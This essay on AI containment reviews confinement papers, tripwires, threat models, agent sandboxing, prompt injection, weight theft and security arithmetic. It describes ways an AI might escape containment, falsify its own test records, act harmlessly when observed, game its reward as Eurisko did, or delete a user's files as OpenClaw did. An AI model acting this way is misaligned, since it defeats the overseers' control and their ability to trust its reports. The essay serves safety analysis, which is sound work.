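Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an Oracle AI that people would question from the start. They warned against relying naively on a virtual world and put more trust in physical isolation. They concluded that keepers should use physical controls in every case, although these alone could not make an Oracle safe.

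Armstrong described the physical controls in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The keepers could put the machine in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, fill the enclosure with inert gas, and give the AI little or no control over moving parts. They could then bury the enclosure in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. He preferred "dumb" precautions because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs. This is good security reasoning, since a wall has almost no attack surface because it runs no software.

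He also considered running the AI on virtual machines nested inside other virtual machines, so that an AI that escaped one false reality would find itself in another. He ranked this below resetting the AI after each run, and thought it useful if both the AI and the questions people asked it were highly technical. The restriction makes sense because Armstrong believed an Oracle could deduce a great deal from any question. A question about prime numbers reveals far less about the outside world than one about chemotherapy, which shows that the people asking have bodies and don't want to die.

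Armstrong argued that a well-designed bunker is worth having even if the AI might persuade its gatekeeper to release it, because it leaves persuasion as the only exit and rules out every escape that requires the AI to manufacture something. He also predicted that further study of such restraints would bring only minor gains, because he thought people probably already knew how to build them. This was less convincing, because engineers understand walls, but isolating a program that has to run on modern computers turned out to be much harder.

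### What a test needs from its container

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy looked for software that could hold an AGI while researchers tested it, and found nothing that met all their requirements. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they reported that every major sandbox and virtual-machine product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the past two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained.

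Their 2016 paper explains the danger with a thought experiment about an AGI that is as capable as one of the smartest humans and whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The AGI explores the game thoroughly and finds programming errors, which are as much a part of its world as running and jumping. Human players have already used such errors to make the game run their own instructions, and anyone who can do that can set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game's score field can hold. But if the researchers' software copies the score into a larger field before showing it to the AGI, the AGI could score even higher by breaking out of the game and into that software. It would then be running on an ordinary server, where it might discover humanity, the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores.

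This AGI breaks out because every barrier keeps it from earning more points, not because it wants to be free. In the same way, the off switch keeps Omohundro's robot from playing more chess. The story improves on the chess robot in one respect, since people really have taken its first step. The later steps are more doubtful. Trial and error teaches a system to repeat what has already earned points, and a long search for flaws in the surrounding software would earn none until it succeeded. To attempt that search, the AGI would have to plan ahead and care more about the recorded score than about the game.

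*The AGI Containment Problem* compares AGI containment with malware containment, the closest problem that security researchers had studied well. A company that studies a virus mainly has to keep it away from other people's computers, and can delete it afterwards. Researchers testing an AGI hope to use it, so they also need to be able to trust the results. Suppose they put the AGI behind an air gap and it falsifies the record of its own test. The air gap preserves confidentiality because no information leaves the room, but the test lacks integrity. The researchers then read the false record, decide that the AGI is harmless and connect it to the internet.

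Some viruses also detect that they are in an analyst's sandbox and behave well there, so an AGI that did this would differ from malware only in degree. The consequences of being fooled differ more, because a security company has misjudged one program among thousands, while AGI developers will give the system more freedom.

The 2016 paper lists six requirements for a container:

- It should block unintended channels in both directions. These include the remains of deleted files and anything the AGI could store in one test and read in the next.
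- The AGI should have no control over the logs, or over what programmers see when they inspect its state.
- The container should support *tripwires*, automatic checks that halt the AGI if it goes somewhere it shouldn't. The AGI should be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
- The same inputs should always produce the same behaviour, with all randomness coming from one recorded starting number, so that researchers can repeat anything odd.
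- After a test, researchers should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state.
- Experiments that share hardware should be unable to signal to each other.

The first requirement repeats Lampson's condition that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Most of the others protect the evidence at least as much as they protect the outside world. An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the rest, and even its help with the first can fail if staff plug something in to get round a technical problem.

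Designers also can't know in advance how strong a container has to be. Researchers test an AGI to learn its abilities and goals, so they can't tell whether a test was safe to run until they have the results.

Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as the AGI changing its own code, from semantic tripwires, which react to the content of its thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. They didn't think anyone could design the contents of semantic tripwires yet, because the algorithms of real AGIs mostly did not exist. Today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought are semantic tripwires of a kind, but they miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out. Babcock and colleagues also worried that developers would switch off any tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms.

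### Light, medium and heavy containment

Yampolskiy and his co-authors thought that proposals like his own, to limit an AI to yes-or-no answers, were too demanding for projects that had competitors, so they sorted containment measures by how much each would burden the developer. The definitions come from the 2016 paper and most of the examples from the 2017 guidelines.

| Class | Cost to the developer | Examples |
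|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much as developing or using a software library | Sandboxes, virtual machines, network firewalls, a power switch within reach |
| Medium | Noticeable losses of performance or convenience | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Severe losses of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A small number of yes-or-no answers, running the whole AI in encrypted form, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

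Babcock and colleagues expected researchers who were still far from AGI to accept only light containment measures. These would still be useful to a group that made a breakthrough by accident, since they might hold the system until somebody noticed. A group that knew it might have a human-level system would probably accept moderately burdensome measures. In a race, anyone who used heavy containment would fall behind.

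The classes rank measures by cost, which is only loosely related to their strength. The power switch costs almost nothing, and an air gap is expensive but does not protect the test results.

Isolation can also interfere with making an AI safe. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary tool for testing AI systems. Later systems would not need it because they would have learned what humans value and would help people correct their mistakes. But an AI can learn human values only from information about people, which would also help it manipulate them. If researchers withheld that information, they might contain the AI well but never be able to release it, because it would not have learned those values.

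The attention to cost is justified because a weak measure that everyone uses can prevent more escapes than a strong one that hardly anyone uses. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of letting a dangerous system escape when they take no precautions, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 65%. If one laboratory adopts heavy containment that prevents 99% of escapes, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten adopt light containment that prevents half of them, it falls to 40%.

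In this example, universal light containment remains the better policy as long as it prevents more than about one escape in ten. It might not do so against a superintelligence, for which Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to be enough.

### Why developers might open the container

Confinement works only if the people who build an AI want to keep it confined. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), a blog post that draws on a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, gives several reasons why they might not. A company whose AI runs the business directly could outcompete companies that wait for a person to approve each decision. Some people may think it wrong to imprison a mind, and others may believe, correctly or not, that their AI is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might reasonably prefer a small chance of rescue by a dangerous AI to near-certain death.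 An AI can also gain control without leaving its container if its advice has been good for so long that nobody has the time or confidence to question it.

Sotala supported the economic argument with the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Trading companies kept trusting algorithms with enormous sums despite the risk of such losses. If anything, the example understates the problem, because Knight Capital's loss fell mainly on the firm itself, which gives other trading firms a reason to be careful. An escaped superintelligence would mostly harm people outside the company that built it, so a company that considered only its own losses would take too little care.

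In an online discussion, Sotala complained that the confinement literature had missed all this. In Chalmers's essay, Yampolskiy's confinement paper, *Thinking inside the box* and the 2016 container paper, Sotala had found only discussion of whether containment was feasible, which gave the impression that successful containment would be enough. The reply was that everyone doing useful work on Oracle AI already knew it would be disastrous for several organisations to have an Oracle for long, and that a safe Oracle was really meant to give a single project a decisive lead, perhaps six months to save the world. According to the reply, researchers didn't say this in public because it sounded too much like asking people to let them run the universe.

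Sotala's complaint is too broad. Chalmers wrote that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints, although he largely set the practical issues aside. He also treated the virtual world as a temporary stage before release. The 2016 container paper starts from the problem that competitive projects wouldn't adopt the measures proposed by then.

The complaint fits Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom better. They end *Thinking inside the box* by discussing how to improve methods of control, without considering whether rival developers would use them. In his companion paper, Armstrong argued that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but would all mean the same thing by a safe Oracle: an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a good reason to think that rivals could share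 a design, but it doesn't show that any of them would stick to it once a less restricted AI became more profitable. Armstrong and Bostrom later studied competition more fully in *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of an AI race written with Carl Shulman, which Babcock and colleagues cited when they ruled out heavy containment under competition.

The answer Sotala received may well describe what some researchers privately believed. If so, the incentive problem is more serious, because a plan that depends on one project keeping its lead fails as soon as another catches up.

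Competition led Chalmers to a different conclusion. Yampolskiy held that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to think it benign. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentaries on his essay, Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He argued that someone would probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign. Whether this is right depends partly on how well a laboratory can tell that its AI is benign, which the container was supposed to help it find out. It also depends on whether a benign AI that arrived first could protect people from a dangerous one that came later.

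### Agents that use their owners' accounts

The early papers described an AI on a sealed machine, with a few people deciding what it could reach. By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents built to act in the outside world. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's December 2026 report *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, CNA reported in October in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

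Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* explains that each Muse agent is contained in its own virtual machine, in effect a personal computer in the cloud, so it can keep working when its owner is away. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* adds that the machine also holds the user's data, so agents can't reach each other. A separate system called Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet and distinguishes reading from writing. PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only* reports that the agent stops to ask before it sends an email or spends money.

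These familiar tools serve a different purpose here. The virtual machine is meant to protect users from one another's agents, not to keep Muse from affecting the world. An email that Muse sends is not an escape by Yampolskiy's definition if the user has authorised it. The role of confinement authority falls largely to each of those 10 million people, few of whom have any training for it.

One of Muse's protections, a payment card that works only once, suits this situation better than a sealed box would. The card, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), keeps the user's real card details hidden. It follows the principle of *least privilege*, which is to give a program only the access it needs for its task. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended this principle for AGI. The principle is harder to apply to an assistant that is supposed to help with everything.

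Isolation does not stop an agent from misusing access that the user has granted. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) cites the case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who gave OpenClaw, a different agent from Muse, access to her email. OpenClaw then deleted files from her Mac. A sandbox could have kept the agent away from the files, but not from messages that it had permission to manage. Some outside services have begun to restrict agents themselves. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

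The popularity of these agents is good evidence for Sotala's claim about incentives. Sotala expected the pressure towards autonomy to appear while AI was still narrow and to grow as it became more general. Sotala also thought that fear of malfunctions would limit established companies more than startups, but Meta was among the first to offer such an agent to the general public. The agents' popularity doesn't show that companies would connect a superintelligence just as readily. If a personal agent loses someone's files or money, the company can compensate the customer and survive. Developers who believed that their next system might kill everyone would have much stronger reasons to keep it isolated, unless they expected a competitor to release one anyway.

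### Sandboxes and AI that finds software flaws

Sandboxes remain standard where people expect a program to make mistakes. Coding agents write software and test it, commonly in a restricted folder or a disposable virtual machine, so that a bad command can't destroy the developer's other files. Researchers who test models' hacking abilities use isolated machines for the same reason. This light containment has spread because it is so little trouble. Even so, developers often loosen it, because an agent needs to download things to finish many ordinary jobs.

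How much a sandbox can be trusted depends on how hard its flaws are to find, and AI has made software flaws easier to find. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered. This helps defenders as well as attackers. Defenders can have an AI search the sandbox's source code for as long as they like and repair what it finds, whereas a confined system has to search from the inside, where a failed attempt may set off a tripwire. For everyday coding agents, AI may therefore make sandboxes safer overall.

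Using AI models to check a sandbox for flaws helps less in the case that worried early AI safety researchers. When developers test a model that is better at finding flaws than any before it, only weaker models have checked its sandbox. The developers could ask the new model to check it too, but they would then be relying on a report from the system they were trying to contain.

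## Threat models: which attackers were counted

To judge whether a sandbox or a wall is strong enough, a security engineer needs a *threat model*, an explicit statement of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what the attackers can do and reach, and which parts of the system the defenders assume are safe. A bank's threat model for its vault might include burglars with drills and clerks who know half the combination. The bank might assume that the police will arrive within twenty minutes and that the vault's maker kept no spare key. It would leave out an army with tanks, because no vault could stop one.

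*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. It describes a threat model as the capabilities that defenders assume an attacker has, including information, computing power and control of the system. A threat model helps designers identify the threats that concern them and explicitly rule others out of scope. They have to rule some out because a dedicated attacker with enough resources can defeat nearly every system.

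The usual threat model for the internet assumes that the computers at both ends of a conversation are safe and that the attacker controls almost everything between them. The attacker can read, delete and alter messages, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. Rescorla and Korver thought it extraordinarily difficult to protect a conversation once an attacker controls either computer, although designers could still limit the damage.

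AI confinement starts with the difficult case in which the machine at one end of the line is itself the attacker, while its keepers control the line. Arkko later proposed that internet engineers also consider endpoints that are malicious, or whose interests simply don't align with those of their users. The proposal was about internet technology in general, but its second category fits an indifferent AI well.

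### The model behind the early papers

Lampson made most of his threat model clear in 1973. He wanted to protect a customer's data from the owner of a program, and he assumed that the owner could write any program and that the customer could trust the supervisor. The AI papers of 2010 to 2014 mostly left their threat models implicit. Yampolskiy's confinement paper discussed several ways an AI might attack its confinement, but a defender can't learn from a list of attacks what the attacker can't do. The table compares a reconstruction of the early AI papers' threat model with the explicit one in the 2017 containment guidelines.

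| | Papers of 2010–2014 | Babcock and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | Humanity | Humanity, and also the test results, monitoring systems and hardware |
| Who attacks | The AI | Mainly the AI, but also disloyal staff and spies |
| The AI's ability | No stated limit | Six kinds of ability, which can vary separately |
| The AI's access | Mostly a text channel to its keepers | Also the software, hardware and data around it |
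| What defenders rely on | Sound walls and honest but fallible operators | Several different barriers and a small, carefully screened staff |

Babcock and colleagues give good support for the entry on unlimited ability. They wrote that existing work had generally assumed a superintelligent AI, and so treated any attack that seemed theoretically possible as within its reach. Yampolskiy was a co-author, so he was partly describing his own earlier paper.

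The assumption that operators are loyal has to be inferred from the stories in the early papers. In these stories, an AI talks a gatekeeper into releasing it, but no rival laboratory bribes the gatekeeper and no employee smuggles the program out. This helps explain why persuasion, almost the only attack left, got so much attention.

Humanity is also harder to define as an asset to protect than a customer's accounts. In his taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, Yampolskiy remarked that people in the West might call an AI malevolent if the Islamic State had built it to enforce religious law, and the Islamic State might say the same of an AI built to enforce liberal democracy. Nearly everyone would count extinction as a loss, so the early papers could ignore such disagreements when they considered only the worst outcomes.

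### Domination as the worst case

Babcock and colleagues based their account of the AI's motives on Omohundro's subgoals. They allowed that his argument might be wrong, but wrote that it would still give "a sort of upper bound" on the difficulty of the problem, since it was hard to imagine anything more dangerous than a superintelligence bent on world domination.

A defence against the most dangerous AI won't necessarily stop weaker ones, because AI threats don't all lie on one scale. An AI that plans to dominate the world needs to keep running, so the threat of a shutdown might restrain it for years, but that threat won't restrain a clumsy system that can't foresee being switched off. A domination plot also doesn't cover everything that people might do. Yampolskiy's taxonomy includes hackers and machine-rights campaigners who help a confined AI escape, and a container that is secure from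 the inside might be easy to open from the outside. The worst case is therefore an upper bound only for attacks that the AI carries out by itself.

The 2017 model is more useful on the attacker's abilities. Babcock and colleagues borrowed a list of six "cognitive superpowers" from Bostrom: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each suggests different attacks. An AI good at strategy and hacking might escape through a software flaw, while one good at manipulation would try to manipulate its keepers. A laboratory can test for these abilities separately and direct its effort accordingly. Babcock and colleagues also wanted researchers to estimate upper and lower limits on how well an AGI could find particular kinds of security flaw, given its intelligence and knowledge.

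They pointed out that keepers have an unusual advantage because they control all the information a confined AI learns from. This makes hiding the details of its container more practical than keeping secrets about a product already in use. How much this helps depends on how much an AI could work out from very little data. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligence might learn a great deal about the world from a tiny amount of data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had argued that learning takes a lot of gradual observation. Developers gave up most of this advantage when they began training language models on human writing.

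### What unlimited ability leaves to rule out

Defenders normally rule out an attack because the attacker lacks something the attack requires. A bank, for example, doesn't defend against tanks because burglars don't have them. Against an attacker with no limits, a defence has to stop every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. A threat model that assumes such an attacker is a poor guide to spending because it gives no reason to fix one weakness before another.

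However, "unlimited ability" combines intelligence with access, and defenders can sometimes cope with unlimited intelligence if they limit access. Cryptographers have proved results of this kind. Suppose two keepers want to exchange a yes-or-no answer over a line that a superintelligence can overhear. Beforehand, they secretly toss a coin. If it lands heads, the sender will give the true answer, and if it lands tails, the opposite one. Let *p* be the probability that the AI gives to a true *yes* before it listens. After it hears *yes*, the probability becomes

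(*p* × ½) / (*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½) = *p*.

Unless the AI knows how the coin landed, it can't learn anything about the answer from what it overheard, however intelligent it is. This is a one-bit version of the *one-time pad*, a cipher that remains secure even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. But it fails if the AI saw the coin or can persuade a keeper to reveal how it landed.

A threat model for a superintelligence can therefore still rule out some attacks. No intelligence can recover information that isn't there, and Armstrong's AI without limbs can't push through a concrete wall. To use these limits, defenders have to know exactly what the AI can see, touch and influence. The early papers were much less specific about this than about how intelligent the AI might be.

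### When the AI's goal needs protecting

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) instead treated the AI's own goal as the asset to protect and tampering with that goal as the attack.

The AI itself was still the main attacker considered. Yampolskiy began with experiments from the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. The rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and ignored food and water until they died. *Wireheading* means getting a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

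Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, had done something similar. It could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. Lenat would sometimes find in the morning that it had rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then met this goal by doing nothing all night. Another time, one of its rules looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a high rating too. To prevent this, Lenat kept the scoring code separate from the code Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy thought this would probably work for systems below human level, but he expected a superintelligence to break the protection or get someone else to break it.

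Many researchers thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would protect its goal without any help. Omohundro's chess robot could increase its count of games won, but wouldn't, because it would foresee that this wins no more games of chess. Yampolskiy replied that no agent can predict the effects of its changes perfectly. Even an agent that judged them with 99% accuracy would be wrong once in a hundred decisions. Since a superintelligence would make trillions of decisions per second, he concluded that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

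With an error rate of 1%, the chance of making *n* independent decisions without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for a hundred decisions and less than 1% for five hundred. But very few of an AI's trillions of decisions need to be about changing its own goal. Some of its errors would be rejecting harmless changes, which would leave the goal as it was, and a cautious agent could refuse any change it wasn't sure about. Yampolskiy's argument shows that foresight doesn't guarantee a stable goal, but the goal wouldn't necessarily fail at once.

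He considered human attackers only in the conclusion. An enemy might use hacking or a virus to turn a military robot against its makers, or might capture and rewire it. He compared this to brainwashing a prisoner of war and suggested that behavioural profiles might reveal the change. Such profiles are better suited to this problem than to confinement, because a robot that has been turned will probably act differently at some point. The defenders' position also differs, because both they and the AI have reason to protect the AI's goal if it is a good one.

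### People who make an AI dangerous on purpose

Yampolskiy's taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, written in 2015 and presented at a workshop in 2016, gives human attackers a much larger role. It sorts dangerous AI systems by what made them dangerous and by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Weapons, sabotage, stolen or altered code, bad training data | Harmful orders, false information, hacking, help to escape |
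| By mistake | Bugs, goals that don't match human values | Misunderstood or badly considered commands |
| Environment | An AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A hardware fault |
| Changes the AI makes to itself | Self-improvement that makes it less likely to follow its rules | A treacherous turn |

The confinement papers were mainly about mistakes and the AI's own conduct. The taxonomy adds the programmer, the tester and "even janitor" with enough access to sabotage a project. The AI can also be a victim, since a criminal could blackmail it into helping if it cares about its own survival or about somebody else.

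Yampolskiy argued that deliberate malice was the most important problem in AI safety. To critics who thought the field's dangers might never appear, he replied that this couldn't be true of a system built to do harm. The reply is good because malicious people certainly exist, while a hostile superintelligence was hypothetical. But stopping them takes more than computer science. Yampolskiy thought little could prevent malevolent AI until the law made creating it a crime, and that somebody would then have to distinguish it from a more effective military weapon. Governments are unlikely to make that distinction in a way that bans their own weapons.

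*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, used the taxonomy as the starting point for classifying risks by cause. It describes the taxonomy as simple and comprehensive, and the paper that introduced the taxonomy was the fifth most cited of those identified for the repository. In the repository's example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain is classed under deliberate causes after deployment.

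Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, defended publishing work on how someone might create a malevolent AI. They argued that computer security stays in balance because its researchers publish attacks as well as defences. AI safety had produced hundreds of papers about building safe machines, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none about malevolent ones. They promised to leave out any detail that would be useful to a wrongdoer, wasn't obvious and couldn't be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to report specific problems, but to publish solutions before any code that demonstrated the problems.

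Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compared this work to a doctor's study of how diseases spread. They added that a safety mechanism doesn't count as working unless it is designed to resist malicious people.

The comparison with computer security was weak in 2016. Publishing a software flaw does good because the developer can fix the program and users can install the fix. Nobody had built an AGI, so there was no developer to warn and nothing to fix. The point about safety mechanisms is stronger and doesn't depend on the case for publishing. If an AI's only safeguard is that it obeys its operator, its safety depends entirely on who gains control of it.

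### Many programs with little authority

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, also approached AGI through computer security, but they wanted to secure the computers outside a sealed box instead of relying on the box. Even if the first AGI never escaped, they expected the knowledge of how to build others to spread, and some people to release the ones they built.

Their preferred method was *capability-based security*, which dates from the 1960s. On most computers, a program has all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a spelling checker could delete that person's photographs. In a capability system, a program can use only what someone explicitly gives it. A spelling checker given one document can change that document but cannot reach the photographs. This applies the principle of least privilege to every program, and even to parts of programs.

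Peterson and colleagues cited seL4, the core of an operating system, as evidence that such systems can be secure. It has a formal proof of its security and had withstood a full-scale simulated attack that, by their account, no other software had survived. They argued that a proof of this kind holds however intelligent the attacker is, so a system formally secure before AGI arrives will remain so afterwards.

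This reasoning is the same as in the coin example and has similar limits. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, but a manufacturer might have built in a backdoor. Programs can also be insecure even when the system they run on is secure. Peterson and colleagues gave the example of the DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Hackers took about $60 million through a bug in the DAO, although Ethereum itself worked correctly.

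They thought adoption was a bigger obstacle than the technology. The world had already built a software industry worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations, and they thought a security mechanism that cost even 3% more was very unlikely to be widely adopted. Small companies could also neglect security as long as attackers preferred larger targets. They hoped secure systems would grow up alongside the old ones and eventually replace them, as personal computers had done with mainframes.

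The second part of their case was political. They described civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, made up of people, institutions and machines with conflicting aims. They wanted many AGI systems with different owners to join it and check one another, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. They argued that designers should try to avoid the worst outcomes rather than look for a perfect goal to give a single AI.

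This plan works best if AI improves gradually, but Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden jump by one system was more likely. They argued that anyone able to constrain such a system could also stop it from taking over, and could then distribute the technology widely. That assumes that the system can be constrained, which is the main point in dispute, and that its developer would give up an enormous lead.

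They also doubted that people would be gullible enough to release a confined AI, and suggested that experiments might settle the question. The persuasion studies of 2025 and 2026 make that doubt harder to justify, though they don't settle the question, and a proof about software can't guarantee how the people using it will behave.

The case for limiting each program's authority doesn't depend on the politics, so these objections don't weaken it. Limiting authority reduces the damage a program can do whether it is faulty, hostile or under someone else's control, and defenders don't have to find out which.

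### Attackers who matter in 2025 and 2026

The early threat model gave little or no place to four kinds of attack that now concern AI developers. The simplest is a user asking an AI for help in harming someone. The early papers treated the user as someone to protect, so they counted an AI that did exactly as it was told as a success. But an obedient AI will also help a malicious user, as when models helped the founder in Lynch and colleagues' experiment to hide a suspicious payment. Yampolskiy's taxonomy, however, does include people who order an AI to do something illegal or dangerous.

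*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or to its user's account. The taxonomy came close to describing this when it mentioned people who lie to an AI and "cognitive" viruses that spread like the ideas of a cult. Most of the early work focused much more on how an AI's words would affect people than on how people's words would affect the AI. Internet engineers would have been better prepared for prompt injection, since they already assumed that an attacker could forge messages.

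Least privilege helps here, at least for agents with narrower jobs than Muse. An agent that can read web pages but can't send email won't leak anything by email, whatever instructions a page contains.

A third attacker steals the model's weights and can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The taxonomy mentions the theft of source code, and Babcock and colleagues expected a laboratory with a working AGI to attract spies. The containment measures in the early papers would have been quite useful against this threat, because a barrier that keeps a program from escaping also makes it harder to steal.

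Limiting the rate of outgoing data works well for protecting a model's weights because they are so large. Copying a trillion one-byte weights takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but about three months at a megabit per second. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason.

Developers can copy a stronger model without a break-in by training their own model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). None of the early barriers would stop distillation, because the customer requests the answers and receives them through the intended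 channel. Limiting each answer to one bit would make distillation far slower, but nobody would pay for such a service.

Whether distillation counts as an attack depends on what is being protected. It threatens a company's investment and perhaps a country's lead, but the early papers were about protecting humanity. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that the practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation matters for safety if the copy acquires dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, which can happen but isn't guaranteed by copying alone.

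### What developers' frameworks rule out

The largest developers now publish frameworks that explain which dangers they prepare for. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all considered malicious users, thieves and, in less detail, the model itself. They also called for developers to measure particular dangerous abilities in a model and to strengthen protections as those abilities increased. This approach is closer to the 2017 guidelines than to the earlier papers, which set no limit on a model's ability.

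The frameworks differed on persuasion, the ability that worried the early authors most. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the abilities its framework tracks and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The two companies had much the same published evidence, so they probably differed over which harms are severe enough for such a framework.

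The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a security standard for the company's most capable models at the time. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies who might try to steal the weights, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic left out such states because it expected these models to add little to the harm those states could already do. That reason becomes weaker as models improve, and the policy called for protection against states once models could greatly speed up AI research.

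## The demand for perfect security and the impossibility proofs

Most security policies, including Anthropic's from 2025, accept that some attackers might succeed, because stopping everyone would cost more than it saved. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued in 2016 that this is unacceptable for a superintelligence. Cybersecurity, they wrote, tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds. A company that loses its customers' data can repair the flaw, but if a superintelligence's safety mechanism fails, everyone may lose everything, and there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. They thought nobody could meet this standard, and they didn't apply it to narrow AI, such as a spam filter, whose failures they considered no worse than ordinary security failures.

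The idea goes back to the Thessaloniki paper of 2011, in which Yampolskiy wrote that a single bug in a self-improving system "will violate all safety guarantees". He expected the number of errors to grow at least in proportion to a system's complexity, and perhaps exponentially. The remark about guarantees is fair, because a guarantee covers every case and one exception makes it false. But a bridge with one bad rivet will probably stay up, even if every rivet was guaranteed to be sound. By 2016 this had become the stronger claim that one failure may end everything, which requires that the AI can use the bug and has a reason to, and that nobody can stop what follows.

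### A theorem that nobody can test

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker proposed that every security system will eventually fail and none is 100% secure, a claim they called the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". They supported it with a long list of failures, including picked locks, robbed vaults, bribed police officers and escapes from the most secure prisons. They wrote that every protection people had produced in thousands of years had eventually failed.

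They offered no proof, so it isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense. Nor can anyone test it, because they added that if your system has not failed, you should "just wait longer". A vault robbery after ten years would confirm the theorem, but five hundred years without one would not refute it, because that may not be long enough. The theorem also doesn't help a bank choose a vault, because it doesn't predict when any vault will fail.

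The list of failures supports the weaker claim that every kind of protection has failed somewhere, not that every individual protection fails. Banks have demolished many vaults that nobody ever robbed, and nobody can rob them now.

Eventual failure is certain if the risk stays the same every year, but not if it falls quickly enough. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and the chance halves each year after that. The chance that it ever fails is then just under 2%. Long-term security therefore depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers learn to find them. The risk could easily rise if an AI keeps improving itself, and this is a better reason for pessimism than the theorem.

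### Many attempts and several layers

Even if a barrier fails only once in 1,000 attempts, an AI that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, the same chance as in the case of the keeper who gives way once in a hundred conversations. To keep the total risk over those attempts to 1%, designers would need a barrier that fails about once in 100,000 attempts.

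The AI's keepers could also limit the number of attempts. If a tripwire halted the AI after its first failed attempt, and the keepers didn't restart it unchanged, the AI would get only one attempt and the risk would stay at 0.1%. Even a tripwire that detected only half of the failed attempts would keep the total risk to about 0.2%, since the AI would get about two attempts on average. If the chance of success is the same on every attempt, detecting failures can therefore reduce the risk more than making the barrier ten times stronger.

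The other standard remedy is *defence in depth*, the use of several different protections, so that the failure of one is not the failure of all. If three independent layers each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together once in a million attempts:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

That figure depends heavily on the layers being independent. If they share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of letting the AI through all of them at once, the total risk is slightly more than 0.1%, about a thousand times what the multiplication suggested. A fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly change it. For example, three nested virtual machines might all run the same simulation software, or one employee might be able to switch off all three layers. Defenders in that position should look for the shared flaw before they build anything else.

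The total risk also depends on what the 0.1% refers to. If it is the chance that the design contains a flaw the AI would find immediately, further attempts don't add to the risk, because the flaw is either there or it isn't. If it is the chance that a tired operator makes a mistake during any one attempt, the risk over 1,000 attempts is again 63%. Inspecting the design before the AI runs might deal with the flaw, but reducing the operator's mistakes requires shorter shifts.

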